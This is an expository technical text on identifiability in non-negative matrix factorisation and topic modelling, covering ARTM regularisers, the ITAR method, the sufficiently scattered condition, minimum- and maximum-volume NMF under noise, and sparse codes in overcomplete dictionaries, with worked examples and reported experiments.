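Vorontsov and Potapenko first tested existing methods on 500 artificial documents of 100 to 600 words. They generated the documents from 30 known topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words, drawing both factors from Dirichlet distributions, the standard distributions over lists of probabilities. They then fitted probabilistic latent semantic analysis (PLSA), which maximises the likelihood alone, and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which adds Dirichlet priors on both factors. Both models recovered the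 product WH much better than W or H individually. LDA did not perform well even with the settings that had generated the data. They conclude that the Dirichlet prior is too weak a regulariser. The result fits that explanation, although local optima and the limited number of words could also have contributed to the errors.

ARTM adds several regularisers to the log-likelihood L and maximises

L(W, H) + Σₖ τₖRₖ(W, H), with L = Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ.

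Here L is the multinomial log-likelihood without its constant term, and πᵢⱼ = Σₜ wᵢₜhₜⱼ, where t indexes topics. The columns of W and H again sum to one. Each coefficient τₖ sets the strength of one regulariser. Because the objective is maximised, a penalty enters with a minus sign.

The algorithm follows from the conditions for a maximum. Write R for the whole weighted sum of regularisers. For a positive entry wᵢₜ, the derivative of the objective must equal a constant λₜ, the Lagrange multiplier that keeps the probabilities in topic t summing to one:

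Σⱼ xᵢⱼhₜⱼ/πᵢⱼ + ∂R/∂wᵢₜ = λₜ.

Now multiply both sides by wᵢₜ. The first term becomes Σⱼ xᵢⱼpₜᵢⱼ, where

pₜᵢⱼ = wᵢₜhₜⱼ/πᵢⱼ.

By Bayes' rule, pₜᵢⱼ is the probability that an occurrence of word i in document j came from topic t. The sum is therefore an estimate of how often topic t produced word i in the whole collection. Call it nᵢₜ. The condition now reads

λₜwᵢₜ = nᵢₜ + wᵢₜ ∂R/∂wᵢₜ.

If the right-hand side is positive for at least one word in the topic, λₜ is positive. An entry of W cannot be negative, so the algorithm replaces negative values on the right by zero, and λₜ is whatever makes the column sum to one:

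wᵢₜ ∝ max(0, nᵢₜ + wᵢₜ ∂R/∂wᵢₜ).

The same steps give the update for the documents, where nₜⱼ estimates how many words of document j came from topic t:

hₜⱼ ∝ max(0, nₜⱼ + hₜⱼ ∂R/∂hₜⱼ).

The algorithm starts from random factors, computes the probabilities pₜᵢⱼ, sums them into counts, applies the two updates and repeats. Without regularisers this is ordinary expectation maximisation for PLSA. To add a regulariser, the analyst needs only its derivative. If the right-hand side of the update is negative for every word in a topic, the analyst drops the topic, so a strong regulariser can also reduce the number of topics. The equations describe a local maximum, however, and Vorontsov and Potapenko left the question of when the repeated updates converge for later work.

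### Smoothing, sparsing and decorrelation

Smoothing adds Σᵢₜ sᵢ log wᵢₜ to the objective, where the amounts sᵢ are positive. Its derivative is sᵢ/wᵢₜ, and multiplying by wᵢₜ leaves sᵢ, so the update becomes

wᵢₜ ∝ nᵢₜ + sᵢ.

A smoothing penalty adds a few imaginary occurrences of every word to every topic, and the analyst can do the same for the topics of each document. If the penalty is read as a log-prior, it corresponds to a Dirichlet prior with parameters 1 + sᵢ, where sᵢ is the number of occurrences added. Vorontsov and Potapenko match it to a simplified LDA algorithm that adds the Dirichlet parameters themselves to the counts.

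The two-word example suggests why it is difficult to select one factorisation with LDA. Smoothing W favours topics that use both words about equally, and selects (7/12, 5/12). Smoothing H favours documents that mix both topics about equally, and selects (1, 0). LDA smooths both, so the result depends on the relative strength of the two priors.

Sparsing reverses the sign:

wᵢₜ ∝ max(0, nᵢₜ − sᵢ).

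With sᵢ = 5, the update removes a word whose estimated count in a topic is 3 but hardly changes a count of 300. Vorontsov and Potapenko point out that a Dirichlet distribution cannot generate exact zeros, although most words do not belong in most topics. Sparsing leaves the objective without a maximum, because minus the logarithm of zero is infinite and a single zero therefore gives an unlimited reward. In the two-word example, sparsing the documents' weights gives this reward along two whole edges of the rectangle, a = 7/12 and b = 5/12. The update can still be useful, but the zeros it produces depend on which counts are small when it begins.

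Decorrelation subtracts γ times the overlap of every pair of topics. The derivative for wᵢₜ is −γ times the word's total probability in the other topics, which gives

wᵢₜ ∝ max(0, nᵢₜ − γwᵢₜ Σₛ≠ₜ wᵢₛ).

Suppose two topics have estimated totals of 20 words each, and one word accounts for 6 in the first and 2 in the second, so its probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 50, the penalty subtracts 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 from both counts. They fall to 4.5 and 0.5, so the ratio between them rises from 3 to 9. After a few more rounds, the word may vanish from the second topic. In the two-word example, this is the penalty that selects (1, 0).

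### An experiment on conference papers

Vorontsov and Potapenko combined the three regularisers on papers from the machine learning conference NIPS. They trained on 1,566 papers with about 2.3 million words, and held out another 174. Each model had 100 topics. Ten were background topics, which smoothing kept broad so that they could absorb words common to most papers. Sparsing and decorrelation acted on the other ninety.

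The results below include four measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word, so lower values mean better predictions. Zeros are the share of zero entries in the ninety specific topics. Purity is the share of a topic's probability that falls on its kernel, the words that clearly belong to it. Coherence measures how much more often a topic's ten most probable words occur near each other than expected by chance. The sparsing in these rows subtracts more from words frequent in the collection.

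| Regularisers | Held-out perplexity | Zeros in W | Purity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PLSA) | 1,923 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| LDA | 1,902 | 0% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Sparsing | 2,507 | 96% | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Smoothing and sparsing | 2,025 | 96% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Decorrelation | 2,025 | 56% | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| All three | 2,026 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Sparsing, decorrelation and background topics together raised the perplexity by 5% over PLSA and changed the topics drastically. Most of the gain in coherence came from decorrelation. Sparsing alone worsened the fit much more, but adding background topics largely restored it. The coherence of the kernel words fell slightly in the last row of Vorontsov and Potapenko's table, from 0.84 to 0.81, although they write that the combination improves all the quality measures at once.

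Some measures changed a good deal after the likelihood had converged, as one would expect if the regularisers were moving the factors through a region of nearly equal fit. The 5% rise in perplexity suggests that the factors also moved some way out of that region.

The timing of the regularisers mattered. According to Tikhonov's theory, the coefficients should shrink to zero during the run, which agrees with the argument for small λ above. Vorontsov and Potapenko instead chose their recommended schedule by watching the same quality measures that they report, on one collection. Smoothing has a constant strength from the start, and decorrelation is as strong as possible without significantly raising the perplexity. Sparsing starts at the tenth of forty rounds and then removes 10% of the remaining words from each topic per round. Vorontsov and Potapenko did not repeat the test with artificial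 documents for their own regularisers, so the experiment shows that ARTM can produce sparse, distinct topics, but not that it recovers true ones.

### Keeping the good topics

Ten years later, Gorbulev, Alekseev and Vorontsov (2024), in *Iterative Improvement of an Additively Regularized Topic Model*, still described topic models as unstable and the search for a good one as long and haphazard. An analyst who changes a setting and retrains the model loses the good topics along with the bad ones. Their method, ITAR, uses regularisers to carry topics from one model to the next.

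After each training run, the program stores topics as good if their coherence would put them in the top fifth of topics from ordinary ARTM-type models on the same collection, and as bad if it would put them in the bottom fifth. The next model starts from a new seed. A smoothing term with a coefficient of a billion or more holds some of its topics at the stored good ones, and a decorrelation term pushes the rest away from all the stored topics, good and bad. This continues for up to twenty runs, or until about 90% of the topics are good.

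The decorrelation term is linear in the stored topics, so it penalises overlap only with their sum. As an unintended result, a new topic can resemble one bad topic if it differs from the rest. A second version, ITAR2, squares each overlap before adding them up.

Gorbulev and colleagues tested the method on several Russian and English collections, with 20 or 50 topics, and gave the competing models twenty runs each, keeping the best. They report these results for 20 topics on PostNauka, a set of 3,404 Russian texts, and for 50 topics on 8,603 articles from Russian Wikipedia:

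| Model | Good topics, PostNauka | Perplexity, PostNauka | Good topics, Wikipedia | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLSA | 20% | 2,990 | 26% | 3,460 |
| LDA | 25% | 2,990 | 24% | 3,480 |
| Decorrelation | 40% | 3,150 | 30% | 3,620 |
| ITAR | 90% | 3,790 | 86% | 4,620 |
| ITAR2 | 90% | 3,750 | 96% | 4,530 |

BERTopic, which groups documents using a neural network, had 75% and 70% good topics and a higher average coherence than either version of ITAR. ITAR's perplexity was 27% higher than PLSA's on PostNauka and 34% higher on Wikipedia, whereas combining all three regularisers in the 2014 experiment raised held-out perplexity by only 5%. Gorbulev and colleagues also tested removing ITAR's terms one at a time on PostNauka. Without the term that fixes good topics, at most half the topics were good. With that term alone, 60% were good, and adding the term that pushes topics away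 from bad ones raised this to 95%.

ITAR scores highly partly because it keeps the topics that pass the coherence threshold and the evaluation then counts how many pass it. Intra-text coherence, which measures the length of the passages that a topic occupies in the running text, provides a better check. When Gorbulev and colleagues selected and judged topics by this measure, ITAR only about matched the best ordinary models. They attribute this to the measure itself, since there cannot be many topics that all occupy long passages. The counts of good topics also don't show whether a second sequence of runs, with other seeds, would collect the same topics.

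### The analyst's preference

A critic may say that a penalty merely lets the analyst decide what the measurements left open. In the two-word example, an analyst who penalises overlapping topics will report "sport" and "politics", while one who favours pure documents will report two kinds of document. Each gets a unique answer, but the choice between the answers comes from the penalty rather than the counts. Dorrell similarly warns that the output of dictionary learning applied to a neural network reflects the method's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

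Without a penalty, the analyst still influences which of the tied solutions comes out, through the starting point, the algorithm and the moment of stopping, usually without having thought about it. Practical considerations can matter just as much. In *Topic modeling of public repositories at scale using names in source code*, Markovtsev and Kant (2017) applied ARTM to the names that programmers use in millions of software projects and labelled 256 topics by hand. They chose ARTM because its software was the fastest in their tests. With a written penalty, readers can at least see which preference produced the topics, replace it and run the program again.

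Such reruns show which conclusions depend on the penalty. In the two-word example, document 1 has more of topic 1 than document 3 does at every point in the rectangle, but whether document 2 is an even mixture depends on which point the penalty selects.

Held-out likelihood on new documents can also reveal topics that are too similar, but not topics that are too far apart. A document with nine uses of "goal" and one of "vote" would fit the topics at (1, 0) perfectly and those at (7/12, 5/12) badly. No new document could fit the topics at (7/12, 5/12) better, because those at (1, 0) can reproduce any mixture of the two words.

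Whether a preference can be wrong depends on what it is about. A chemist who requires a concentration to rise and fall only once is making a claim about the reaction, which another experiment could refute. An analyst who asks for coherent topics is instead claiming that readers will find them useful. A coherence of 0.96 supports that claim, but it does not show that anyone wrote the papers by mixing those topics.

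## When the chosen non-negative factors are the true ones

A penalty can make a factorisation unique, but to show that the unique factors generated the data, the analyst has to assume something about the true factors. Mathematicians have found several such assumptions for NMF, and the strongest also makes the factors easy to find.

### Parts that occur alone

Separability is the condition that every part occurs alone in at least one data point. In a collection of articles, it means that each topic has at least one article about only that topic. The column of X for that article is then a multiple of the topic's column in W. A hyperspectral camera records how much light each spot on the ground reflects at many wavelengths. The columns of X are then pixels, and the parts are the spectra of materials such as soil or water. Separability means that each material has a pure pixel, which shows only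 that material. Analysts of text more often apply the condition with words as the data points, assuming that each topic has an anchor word that no other topic uses.

Suppose the columns of X and W sum to one, so that each document is a weighted average of the topics. If separability holds, each topic appears among the documents, and every other document lies between the topics. The topics are therefore the corners of the shape that the documents form.

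The successive projection algorithm, which Fu and colleagues describe in the 2018 review, finds these corners one at a time. It starts with the longest column of X. By the triangle inequality, an average of several topics cannot be longer than the longest of them, so this column belongs to a pure document. It then removes from every column its component in the direction of the chosen one, picks the longest remainder, and repeats until it has r documents. The algorithm is very fast and tolerates a little noise, but a wrong choice affects every later round.

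Separability of H alone does not make the factorisation unique. In the two-word example, documents 1 and 3 are pure at (7/12, 5/12), but every other point of the rectangle still fits the counts. The algorithm returns (7/12, 5/12) because it chooses the topics from among the documents, a criterion in addition to fit. Plain NMF uses only fit and non-negativity, so uniqueness also requires a condition on the other factor. For example, the factorisation is unique if both factors are separable.

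David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave the first uniqueness theorem of this kind in 2004. It applies to images made of several parts, each of which can take several positions. The parts are unique if every position of every part has a pixel that is lit only by that part in that position, and the collection includes every combination of positions. The Swimmer images meet these conditions once the body is removed, because they include all 256 combinations of limb positions. The theorem does not cover face photographs, the application that made NMF famous, because a collection of them does not include every combination of eyes, noses and mouths.

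### Some parts unique, others not

Sometimes the data determine one part and leave the others open. Chemists have long looked for such cases, because a single reliable spectrum can be enough to identify a substance. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* turns their rules of thumb into theorems, for exact factorisations in which the number of parts equals the rank of the table. One of its examples, read as word counts, is this table:

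| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word b | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Word c | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Word d | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Word e | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The simplest factorisation makes each document its own topic. In any other factorisation into three topics, document 1 can contain only topics that use neither word d nor word e. The rows for these two words are not proportional, so at least two topics must use d or e. That leaves one topic for document 1, whose word proportions must match the document's. Topic 1 is therefore identifiable.

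Topics 2 and 3 are not identifiable. Topic 2 uses every word that topic 1 uses, so the analyst can subtract a little of topic 1 from it and add the same amount of topic 1 to document 2. In general, a part can be identifiable only if every other part uses at least one word that it does not. The paid-work routine in the Dutch time budgets does not meet this condition, so we could subtract some of the domestic-work routine from it.

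The argument for topic 1 also works in general. A part is identifiable if it occurs alone in some data point and the rows of W in which it is zero have rank r − 1. Without word e, the rank condition would fail. Topic 1 would still lack word d and document 1 would still be pure, but there would be a second factorisation in which document 1 mixes two topics, one with words a and b and the other with a and c. Searching for small changes to the original factorisation would not reveal the second one, because every exact factorisation close to the original still contains topic 1.

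If every part meets both requirements, the whole factorisation is unique. The 2018 review summarises the early uniqueness theorems more loosely, as requiring one factor to be separable and every column of the other to contain a zero, with the zeros in different rows. Taken literally, these conditions are too weak to guarantee uniqueness. The three-word table at the beginning meets them with its two-word topics, but one-word topics fit the table equally well. Each two-word topic is zero in only one row, so the rank is one when it should be two.

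### The sufficiently scattered condition

Many collections contain no pure documents. In 2014, Kejun Huang and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem under the weaker sufficiently scattered condition (SSC).

The case of three topics is the easiest to picture. If the topic amounts in each document are rescaled to sum to one, each document is a point in a triangle with one corner for each topic. Documents at a corner have one topic, those elsewhere on a side have two, and those in the interior have all three. Separability requires a document at every corner, so the convex hull of the documents fills the triangle. The SSC requires only that the hull contains the circle inscribed in the triangle, which touches each side at its midpoint.

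For r topics, the circle becomes a cone,

C = {x : x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖},

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Write cone(H) for all the sums of columns of H with non-negative weights. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, define the SSC by two requirements:

- cone(H) contains C.
- If a vector y satisfies Hᵀy ≥ 0 and y₁ + … + yᵣ = ‖y‖, then only one of its entries differs from zero.

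The requirement on y excludes borderline cases, in which the hull only just contains the circle.

For example, suppose six documents each combine two of the three topics, one document for every choice of main and minor topic, and the main topic has share s. Their hull is a hexagon, the triangle without the corners where one topic's share exceeds s. On the triangle's inscribed circle, a topic's share is at most 2/3. If s is 3/4, the hexagon contains the circle and the three cut sides do not touch it, so the SSC holds although every document is a mixture. If s is exactly 2/3, all six sides touch the circle. The documents then also fit inside an upside-down copy of the original triangle, and the requirement on y fails for y = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). If s is below 2/3, the upside-down triangle that fits around the documents is smaller than the original.

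The SSC requires zeros because the hull must reach the midpoint of each side of the triangle. If only one document lay there, the hull would have a corner at that point and would cut into the circle. At least two documents must therefore lie on each side, so each topic must be absent from at least two documents. With r topics, each row of H needs at least r − 1 zeros, which is a mild requirement in a large collection. Huang and colleagues observed that random matrices with that many zeros per topic nearly always satisfy the SSC. Zeros alone are not sufficient, however, since the six documents have them for every s between 1/2 and 1 but do not satisfy the SSC throughout that range.

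With two topics, √(r − 1) equals 1 and C is the whole non-negative quadrant. The SSC is then no weaker than separability.

### Why Q can only reorder and rescale

Huang and colleagues proved that plain NMF is unique if H and Wᵀ both satisfy the SSC. The number of parts must also equal the rank of the table, as with partial identifiability, because any other exact factorisation then has the form WQ and Q⁻¹H.

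Fu and colleagues explain the theorem geometrically in their review. If Q⁻¹ rotates or enlarges the region that the documents occupy, some amounts become negative. If Q⁻¹ shrinks that region, Q enlarges the corresponding region for the words, and some entries of W become negative.

To prove this algebraically, let y be a row of Q⁻¹. Its products with the columns of H are entries of Q⁻¹H, so they cannot be negative. Since C lies inside cone(H), the product of y with any point of C cannot be negative either. The entries of y must therefore sum to at least ‖y‖. The columns of Q have the same property, because the rows of W are scattered too.

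Let αₖ be the sum of row k of Q⁻¹, and βₖ the sum of column k of Q. By Hadamard's inequality, the absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of the rows, or of the columns. Therefore

1 = |det Q⁻¹| |det Q| ≤ (α₁β₁)(α₂β₂) ⋯ (αᵣβᵣ).

The numbers αₖβₖ are positive and add up to the sum of all the entries of QQ⁻¹, which is r because QQ⁻¹ is the identity matrix. Since r positive numbers with a sum of r have a product of at most 1, both sides of the inequality must equal 1, so each row of Q⁻¹ has a sum equal to its length. By the requirement on y, each row then has a single non-zero entry, so Q can only reorder and rescale the topics.

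The six documents with s = 3/4 can illustrate the theorem. Suppose there are also six words, each dividing its use between two of the three topics in the ratio three to one, again with one for each of the six possible arrangements. No document is pure and no topic has an anchor word, but the table has only one non-negative factorisation into three topics.

In practice, the two factors rarely both satisfy the condition. Vu Thanh expects H to satisfy it in typical applications, because most data points contain few parts, but W often has too few zeros. For example, most materials reflect some light at every wavelength, so their spectra contain no zeros.

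### Minimum volume

Minimum-volume NMF removes the conditions on zeros in W by adding a criterion. Among the factorisations that fit, it selects the one with the smallest

det(WᵀW),

where the columns of H must be non-negative and sum to one. The square root of this determinant, divided by r!, is the volume of the shape whose corners are the columns of W and the origin. The idea comes partly from remote sensing, where Craig proposed in 1994 that the smallest simplex around the pixels should have the true materials as its corners.

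Two groups proved versions of this in 2015. If H satisfies the SSC, its columns sum to one, and W has rank r, the minimum-volume solution is unique and consists of the true factors. The proof uses only half of the previous argument. Since the columns of both H and Q⁻¹H sum to one, so do the columns of Q⁻¹. The row sums αₖ then add up to r, so their product is at most 1, and hence so is |det Q⁻¹|. Replacing W by WQ multiplies the squared volume by (det Q)², which is at least 1 and equals 1 only if Q reorders the parts. The proof does not depend on the signs of the entries of W, so W may have no zeros and may have negative entries.

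Fu and colleagues tested several criteria on simulated tables without noise. In every case, 35% of the entries of H were zero. These are the mean squared errors of the recovered H with ten parts:

| Method | W with 35% zeros | W positive, no zeros | W with negative entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive projection | 0.10 | 0.042 | 0.73 |
| Plain NMF | 0.0005 | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| Minimum volume, amounts in each data point sum to one | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 |
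| Minimum volume, amounts of each part sum to one | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The error of plain NMF rose about eightyfold when W had no zeros, while minimum volume was unaffected. Ordinary minimum volume failed in the last column because the amounts in the simulated data did not sum to one. Rescaling each column of X normally corrects this, but not when W has negative entries.

The method in the last row, from the 2017 letter by Fu and colleagues, fixes the total amount of each part over the whole data set, so the data need no rescaling. The letter describes this as losing no generality, since the scale of a part is arbitrary. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) warns that this constraint often destroys identifiability when some parts are much more common than others. The triangle suggests why, since rescaling a topic moves the documents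 but not the circle. If topic 1 has three times the total of either other topic, a document with three-quarters of topic 1 and one-quarter of topic 2 becomes an even mixture. The rescaled documents may then no longer surround the circle, and the theorem applies only if they do. Simulations with random amounts would not reveal this problem, because they make all the parts about equally common.

Minimum volume also has a statistical interpretation. A uniform Dirichlet distribution on the amounts makes all mixtures of the topics equally likely, so documents spread evenly over the simplex formed by the topics. The probability density at each document is one divided by the volume of this simplex. For n documents, the likelihood is 1/volumeⁿ if the simplex contains them all, and zero otherwise. The smallest simplex that contains the documents therefore has the highest likelihood. *Robustness of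 Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) also notes this. The likelihood averages over the possible amounts, which breaks the tie between exact factorisations.

### A unique answer that is wrong

In the two-word example, det(WᵀW) equals (a − b)². The three points we have been comparing have these squared volumes:

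| a, b | Squared volume | Relative likelihood under evenly spread mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 1/4 | 8 |
| 7/12, 5/12 | 1/36 | 216 |

The unique minimum over the whole rectangle is at (7/12, 5/12). Suppose that the writers used the topics at (3/4, 1/4), so that every document has between one-third and two-thirds of each topic. Minimising volume still gives (7/12, 5/12). In that solution, topic 1 uses "goal" 58% of the time instead of the true 75%, and documents 1 and 3 each have a single topic, although both are really mixtures. The topics are wrong even though the solution is unique, fits the data perfectly and would be returned by every run of a good algorithm.

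The theorem does not apply here because no document is pure, and with two topics the SSC requires pure documents. Whether more data would help depends on how articles mix the topics. If all mixtures are equally likely, three documents cover on average half the distance between the two topics, and a hundred cover 98% of it, so the error shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If every article has between one-third and two-thirds of each topic, the estimate stays at (7/12, 5/12) however many articles the analyst collects. New articles would also fit the estimated topics perfectly, so a test on held-out documents would not reveal the mistake.

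The same thing can happen with three topics. If the main topic in each of the six documents has a share of only 3/5, the upside-down triangle has 64% of the area of the true one. Each of its corners is 3/5 of each of two true topics, minus 1/5 of the third. If the method allows these corners, minimising volume cannot return the true topics, because the upside-down triangle is smaller.

### Noise

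The theorems so far assume that WH reproduces the table exactly. With any positive amount of noise, however small, some tables generated by factors that satisfy the SSC have a minimum-volume solution that is far from the truth. The six-document example suggests how this can happen. If s is 0.67, the true triangle is only slightly smaller than the upside-down one, and small errors in the documents can make the upside-down one smaller.

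Barbarino, Gillis and Saha prove that minimum volume does tolerate noise under a stronger condition, the expanded SSC. It replaces C by a larger cone,

Cₚ = {x ≥ 0 : x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ p‖x‖},

with p between 1 and √(r − 1), and requires cone(H) to contain it. In the triangle, this means drawing a larger circle around the same centre, and requiring the hull to contain as much of the circle as lies inside the triangle. At p = 1 the condition is separability, and as p approaches √(r − 1) it approaches the ordinary SSC. For the six documents with s = 3/4, the condition holds down to p ≈ 1.30, in a range from 1 to 1.41.

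The noise level ε is the length of the largest error in any column of X. The method now minimises det(WᵀW) among factors that reproduce every column to within ε. Barbarino and colleagues prove that if ε is below a threshold, the error in each recovered part is at most a multiple of √ε, so halving this bound requires cutting the noise to a quarter. The threshold falls to zero as p approaches √(r − 1), which agrees with the failure of the ordinary SSC. It is also proportional to the smallest singular value of W, which is close to zero when one part is nearly a blend of the others. Finally, the threshold scales as r^(−9/2), where r is the number of parts, so doubling r divides it by about 23 if the other terms stay the same.

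When p is close enough to 1, a second theorem holds under more noise and bounds the error by a multiple of ε itself plus a term proportional to r(p − 1), which is zero only under exact separability.

These results show that minimum volume can be robust to noise, which had been an open question since the noiseless theorems. An analyst cannot use them to judge how far to trust a given factorisation, because the formulas contain constants without stated values and depend on the true W and on p. A single badly corrupted pixel can also put a data set outside the guarantee, since ε is the largest error in any column.

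### Minimum and maximum volume on real images

With real data, analysts usually add the volume to the misfit as a penalty. Vu Thanh and Gillis examine the version

‖X − WH‖² + λ log det(WᵀW + δI),

where δ is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm finite. They applied it to Samson, a hyperspectral image that contains mainly water, soil and trees. Water reflects little light, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume considerably and hardly worsens the fit. With λ = 1, the estimated spectrum of water was zero at 24 wavelengths, and with λ = 50 it was zero at 36. The correct number is none, since water does not absorb all the light at any wavelength. On another image, Moffett, a penalty with λ = 1 separated the materials better than plain NMF but still mistook some trees for water. At λ = 50, one of the three spectra became zero everywhere.

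Vu Thanh and Gillis propose making the volume of H as large as possible instead. Without noise this is the same criterion, because replacing W by WQ multiplies det(WᵀW) by (det Q)² and divides det(HHᵀ) by the same number. With noise, the two behave differently. The new objective is

½‖X − WH‖² − λ log det(HHᵀ + δI).

Maximising the volume of H does not directly reward shrinking a spectrum, so a dark material is less likely to vanish. The volume is large when the materials rarely share pixels. As λ grows, the method therefore assigns each pixel to a single material, and eventually gives all the materials the same number of pixels.

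On Samson, a stronger penalty corrected some of the pixels that the method had mistaken for water, but the rest, which lay in shadow, were still wrong. Because the amounts in each pixel must sum to one, the model can fit a dark pixel only by assigning it to a dark material. At λ = 50, the method assigned every pixel a single material, although some contain both soil and trees. Vu Thanh and Gillis also introduce a normalised variant that allows materials to cover unequal areas, and report that it outperforms both other methods.

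These experiments use few images, and the comparison with the true materials is partly visual. Still, they show that two criteria with the same guarantee can make different errors on the same image, a practical problem that the noiseless theorems cannot reveal.

### Checking the condition

Checking the SSC is NP-hard, as is NMF itself, but Gillis and Luce show that a computer can often get an exact answer when the number of parts is moderate. Their program first tests a simple necessary condition. For the triangle, the condition is that the midpoint of each side lies in the hull of the documents, which the program can check by solving systems of linear inequalities.

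It then looks for the longest vector x that satisfies

x₁ + … + xᵣ = 1 and Hᵀx ≥ 0.

The vectors with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere always qualify and have length 1. The SSC holds if no other qualifying vector has length 1 or more. For the six documents with s = 3/5, the midpoints all lie in the hull, so H passes the simple test. But x = (−1/2, 3/4, 3/4) also qualifies and has length 1.17, so the SSC fails.

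Maximising a length is difficult because there can be many local maxima. Gillis and Luce use the commercial solver Gurobi, which divides the possible values of x into smaller and smaller boxes and discards those that cannot contain a longer vector. On random matrices with up to ten parts, the average time was at most 1.1 seconds with five data points per part, and 6.3 seconds with ten. The slowest cases were close to the boundary between satisfying and violating the condition. Gillis and Luce report that the method can handle up to a few dozen parts. If a time limit stops the search, the analyst knows only that the solver has not found a violation.

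The analyst can run the program only on the estimated H. For plain NMF without noise, this is enough. If the estimated factors reproduce the table and both pass, no other non-negative factorisation with the same number of parts exists, so any true factors of that form must be the same ones. For minimum volume, a pass shows only that no other factorisation has an equal or smaller volume. In the two-word example, the estimate at (7/12, 5/12) has two pure documents and passes, but the true H at (3/4, 1/4) would fail. To discover the error, the analyst would need information from outside the table, such as the writers' account of whether any article keeps to one topic.

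## Sparsity and dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions

The uniqueness theorems for NMF apply to linearly independent parts, so they cover at most as many parts as there are measurements in each data point. Some data are better described with more parts. For example, sinusoids describe sustained musical notes compactly, while wavelets, which are short local waves, do better with sharp edges in images. For signals that contain both kinds of structure, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, combine the two sets of atoms into one dictionary. Each set has n atoms for n-dimensional data, so the dictionary has 2n atoms and is overcomplete.

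When a dictionary is overcomplete, the data do not determine the codes uniquely, even if W is known exactly, so choosing the codes requires a further criterion. The matrix Q does not describe this ambiguity.

### Many codes for one data point

Let x be one data point with n entries and h its code with m entries, so that x = Wh. If m is greater than n, there is a non-zero vector v with Wv = 0. Adding any multiple of v to h gives another code for the same x.

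Three atoms in the plane are enough to see this. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ have length 1 and point at 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, √3/2).

The middle atom, a₂, is the sum of the other two. The data point x = a₂ therefore has the code (0, 1, 0), which uses one atom, and the code (1, 0, 1), which uses two. More generally, it has the code (t, 1 − t, t) for every number t.

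| t | Code | Atoms used | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring non-negative codes still allows every t from 0 to 1. A penalty on the sum of squares selects t = 1/3, which uses all three atoms. An L1 penalty selects t = 0, which uses only one atom, because the sum of absolute values is 1 + t for t between 0 and 1 and increases as t moves away from that range in either direction.

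The L1 penalty does not always select the code that generated the data. Suppose the true code is (2, 0, 1), and the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 2, −1) give the same data point. All three use two atoms, so counting atoms does not distinguish them. Their L1 norms are 3, 2 and 3, so the L1 penalty selects (1, 1, 0) instead of the true code.

### When the sparsest code is unique

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. In the example, no two atoms are parallel but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Psychometricians had already used a closely related number, the Kruskal rank, to study the uniqueness of other decompositions.

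If the number of atoms a code uses is less than half the spark, it is the only code for that data point with so few atoms. To prove this, let h be such a code and h′ any other code for the same x. Then W(h − h′) = 0, so the atoms with non-zero entries in h − h′ are linearly dependent, and their number is at least the spark. Each of them appears in h or h′. Since h uses fewer than half the spark, h′ must use more than half the spark.

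In the example, half the spark is 1.5, so the one-atom code for a₂ is the unique sparsest code. The theorem gives no guarantee for codes with two atoms. Bruckstein and colleagues call the theorem surprising because an analyst who knows the spark can confirm that a code is the sparsest possible by counting its atoms.

If the entries of W are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the spark is n + 1 with probability one. Every code that uses at most n/2 atoms is then the unique sparsest code for its signal, however many atoms the dictionary contains. But finding the spark of a given dictionary requires a search through combinations of atoms, and is at least as hard as finding the sparsest code.

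### Coherence and restricted isometry

Mutual coherence is easier to compute. For atoms of length 1, it is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, written μ. It gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose p atoms are dependent, so that c₁a₁ + … + cₚaₚ = 0, and let c₁ be the largest coefficient in absolute value. Taking the inner product of the sum with a₁ gives

|c₁| ≤ μ(|c₂| + … + |cₚ|) ≤ μ(p − 1)|c₁|,

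so p is at least 1 + 1/μ. A code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 atoms is therefore the unique sparsest. In the example μ is 1/2 and the bound is exactly 3.

In high dimensions the bound is usually far too conservative. The coherence of m atoms in n dimensions is at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 200 atoms in 100 dimensions this is 0.071, so coherence can never guarantee uniqueness for representations that use more than seven atoms. The spark of a random dictionary of that size guarantees it for up to 50.

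Dictionaries made of two orthogonal bases have a stronger guarantee, which covers codes with fewer than 1/μ atoms. The earliest results were for dictionaries of this kind, with one basis of spikes and the other of sinusoids. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, extended the theory to other dictionaries.

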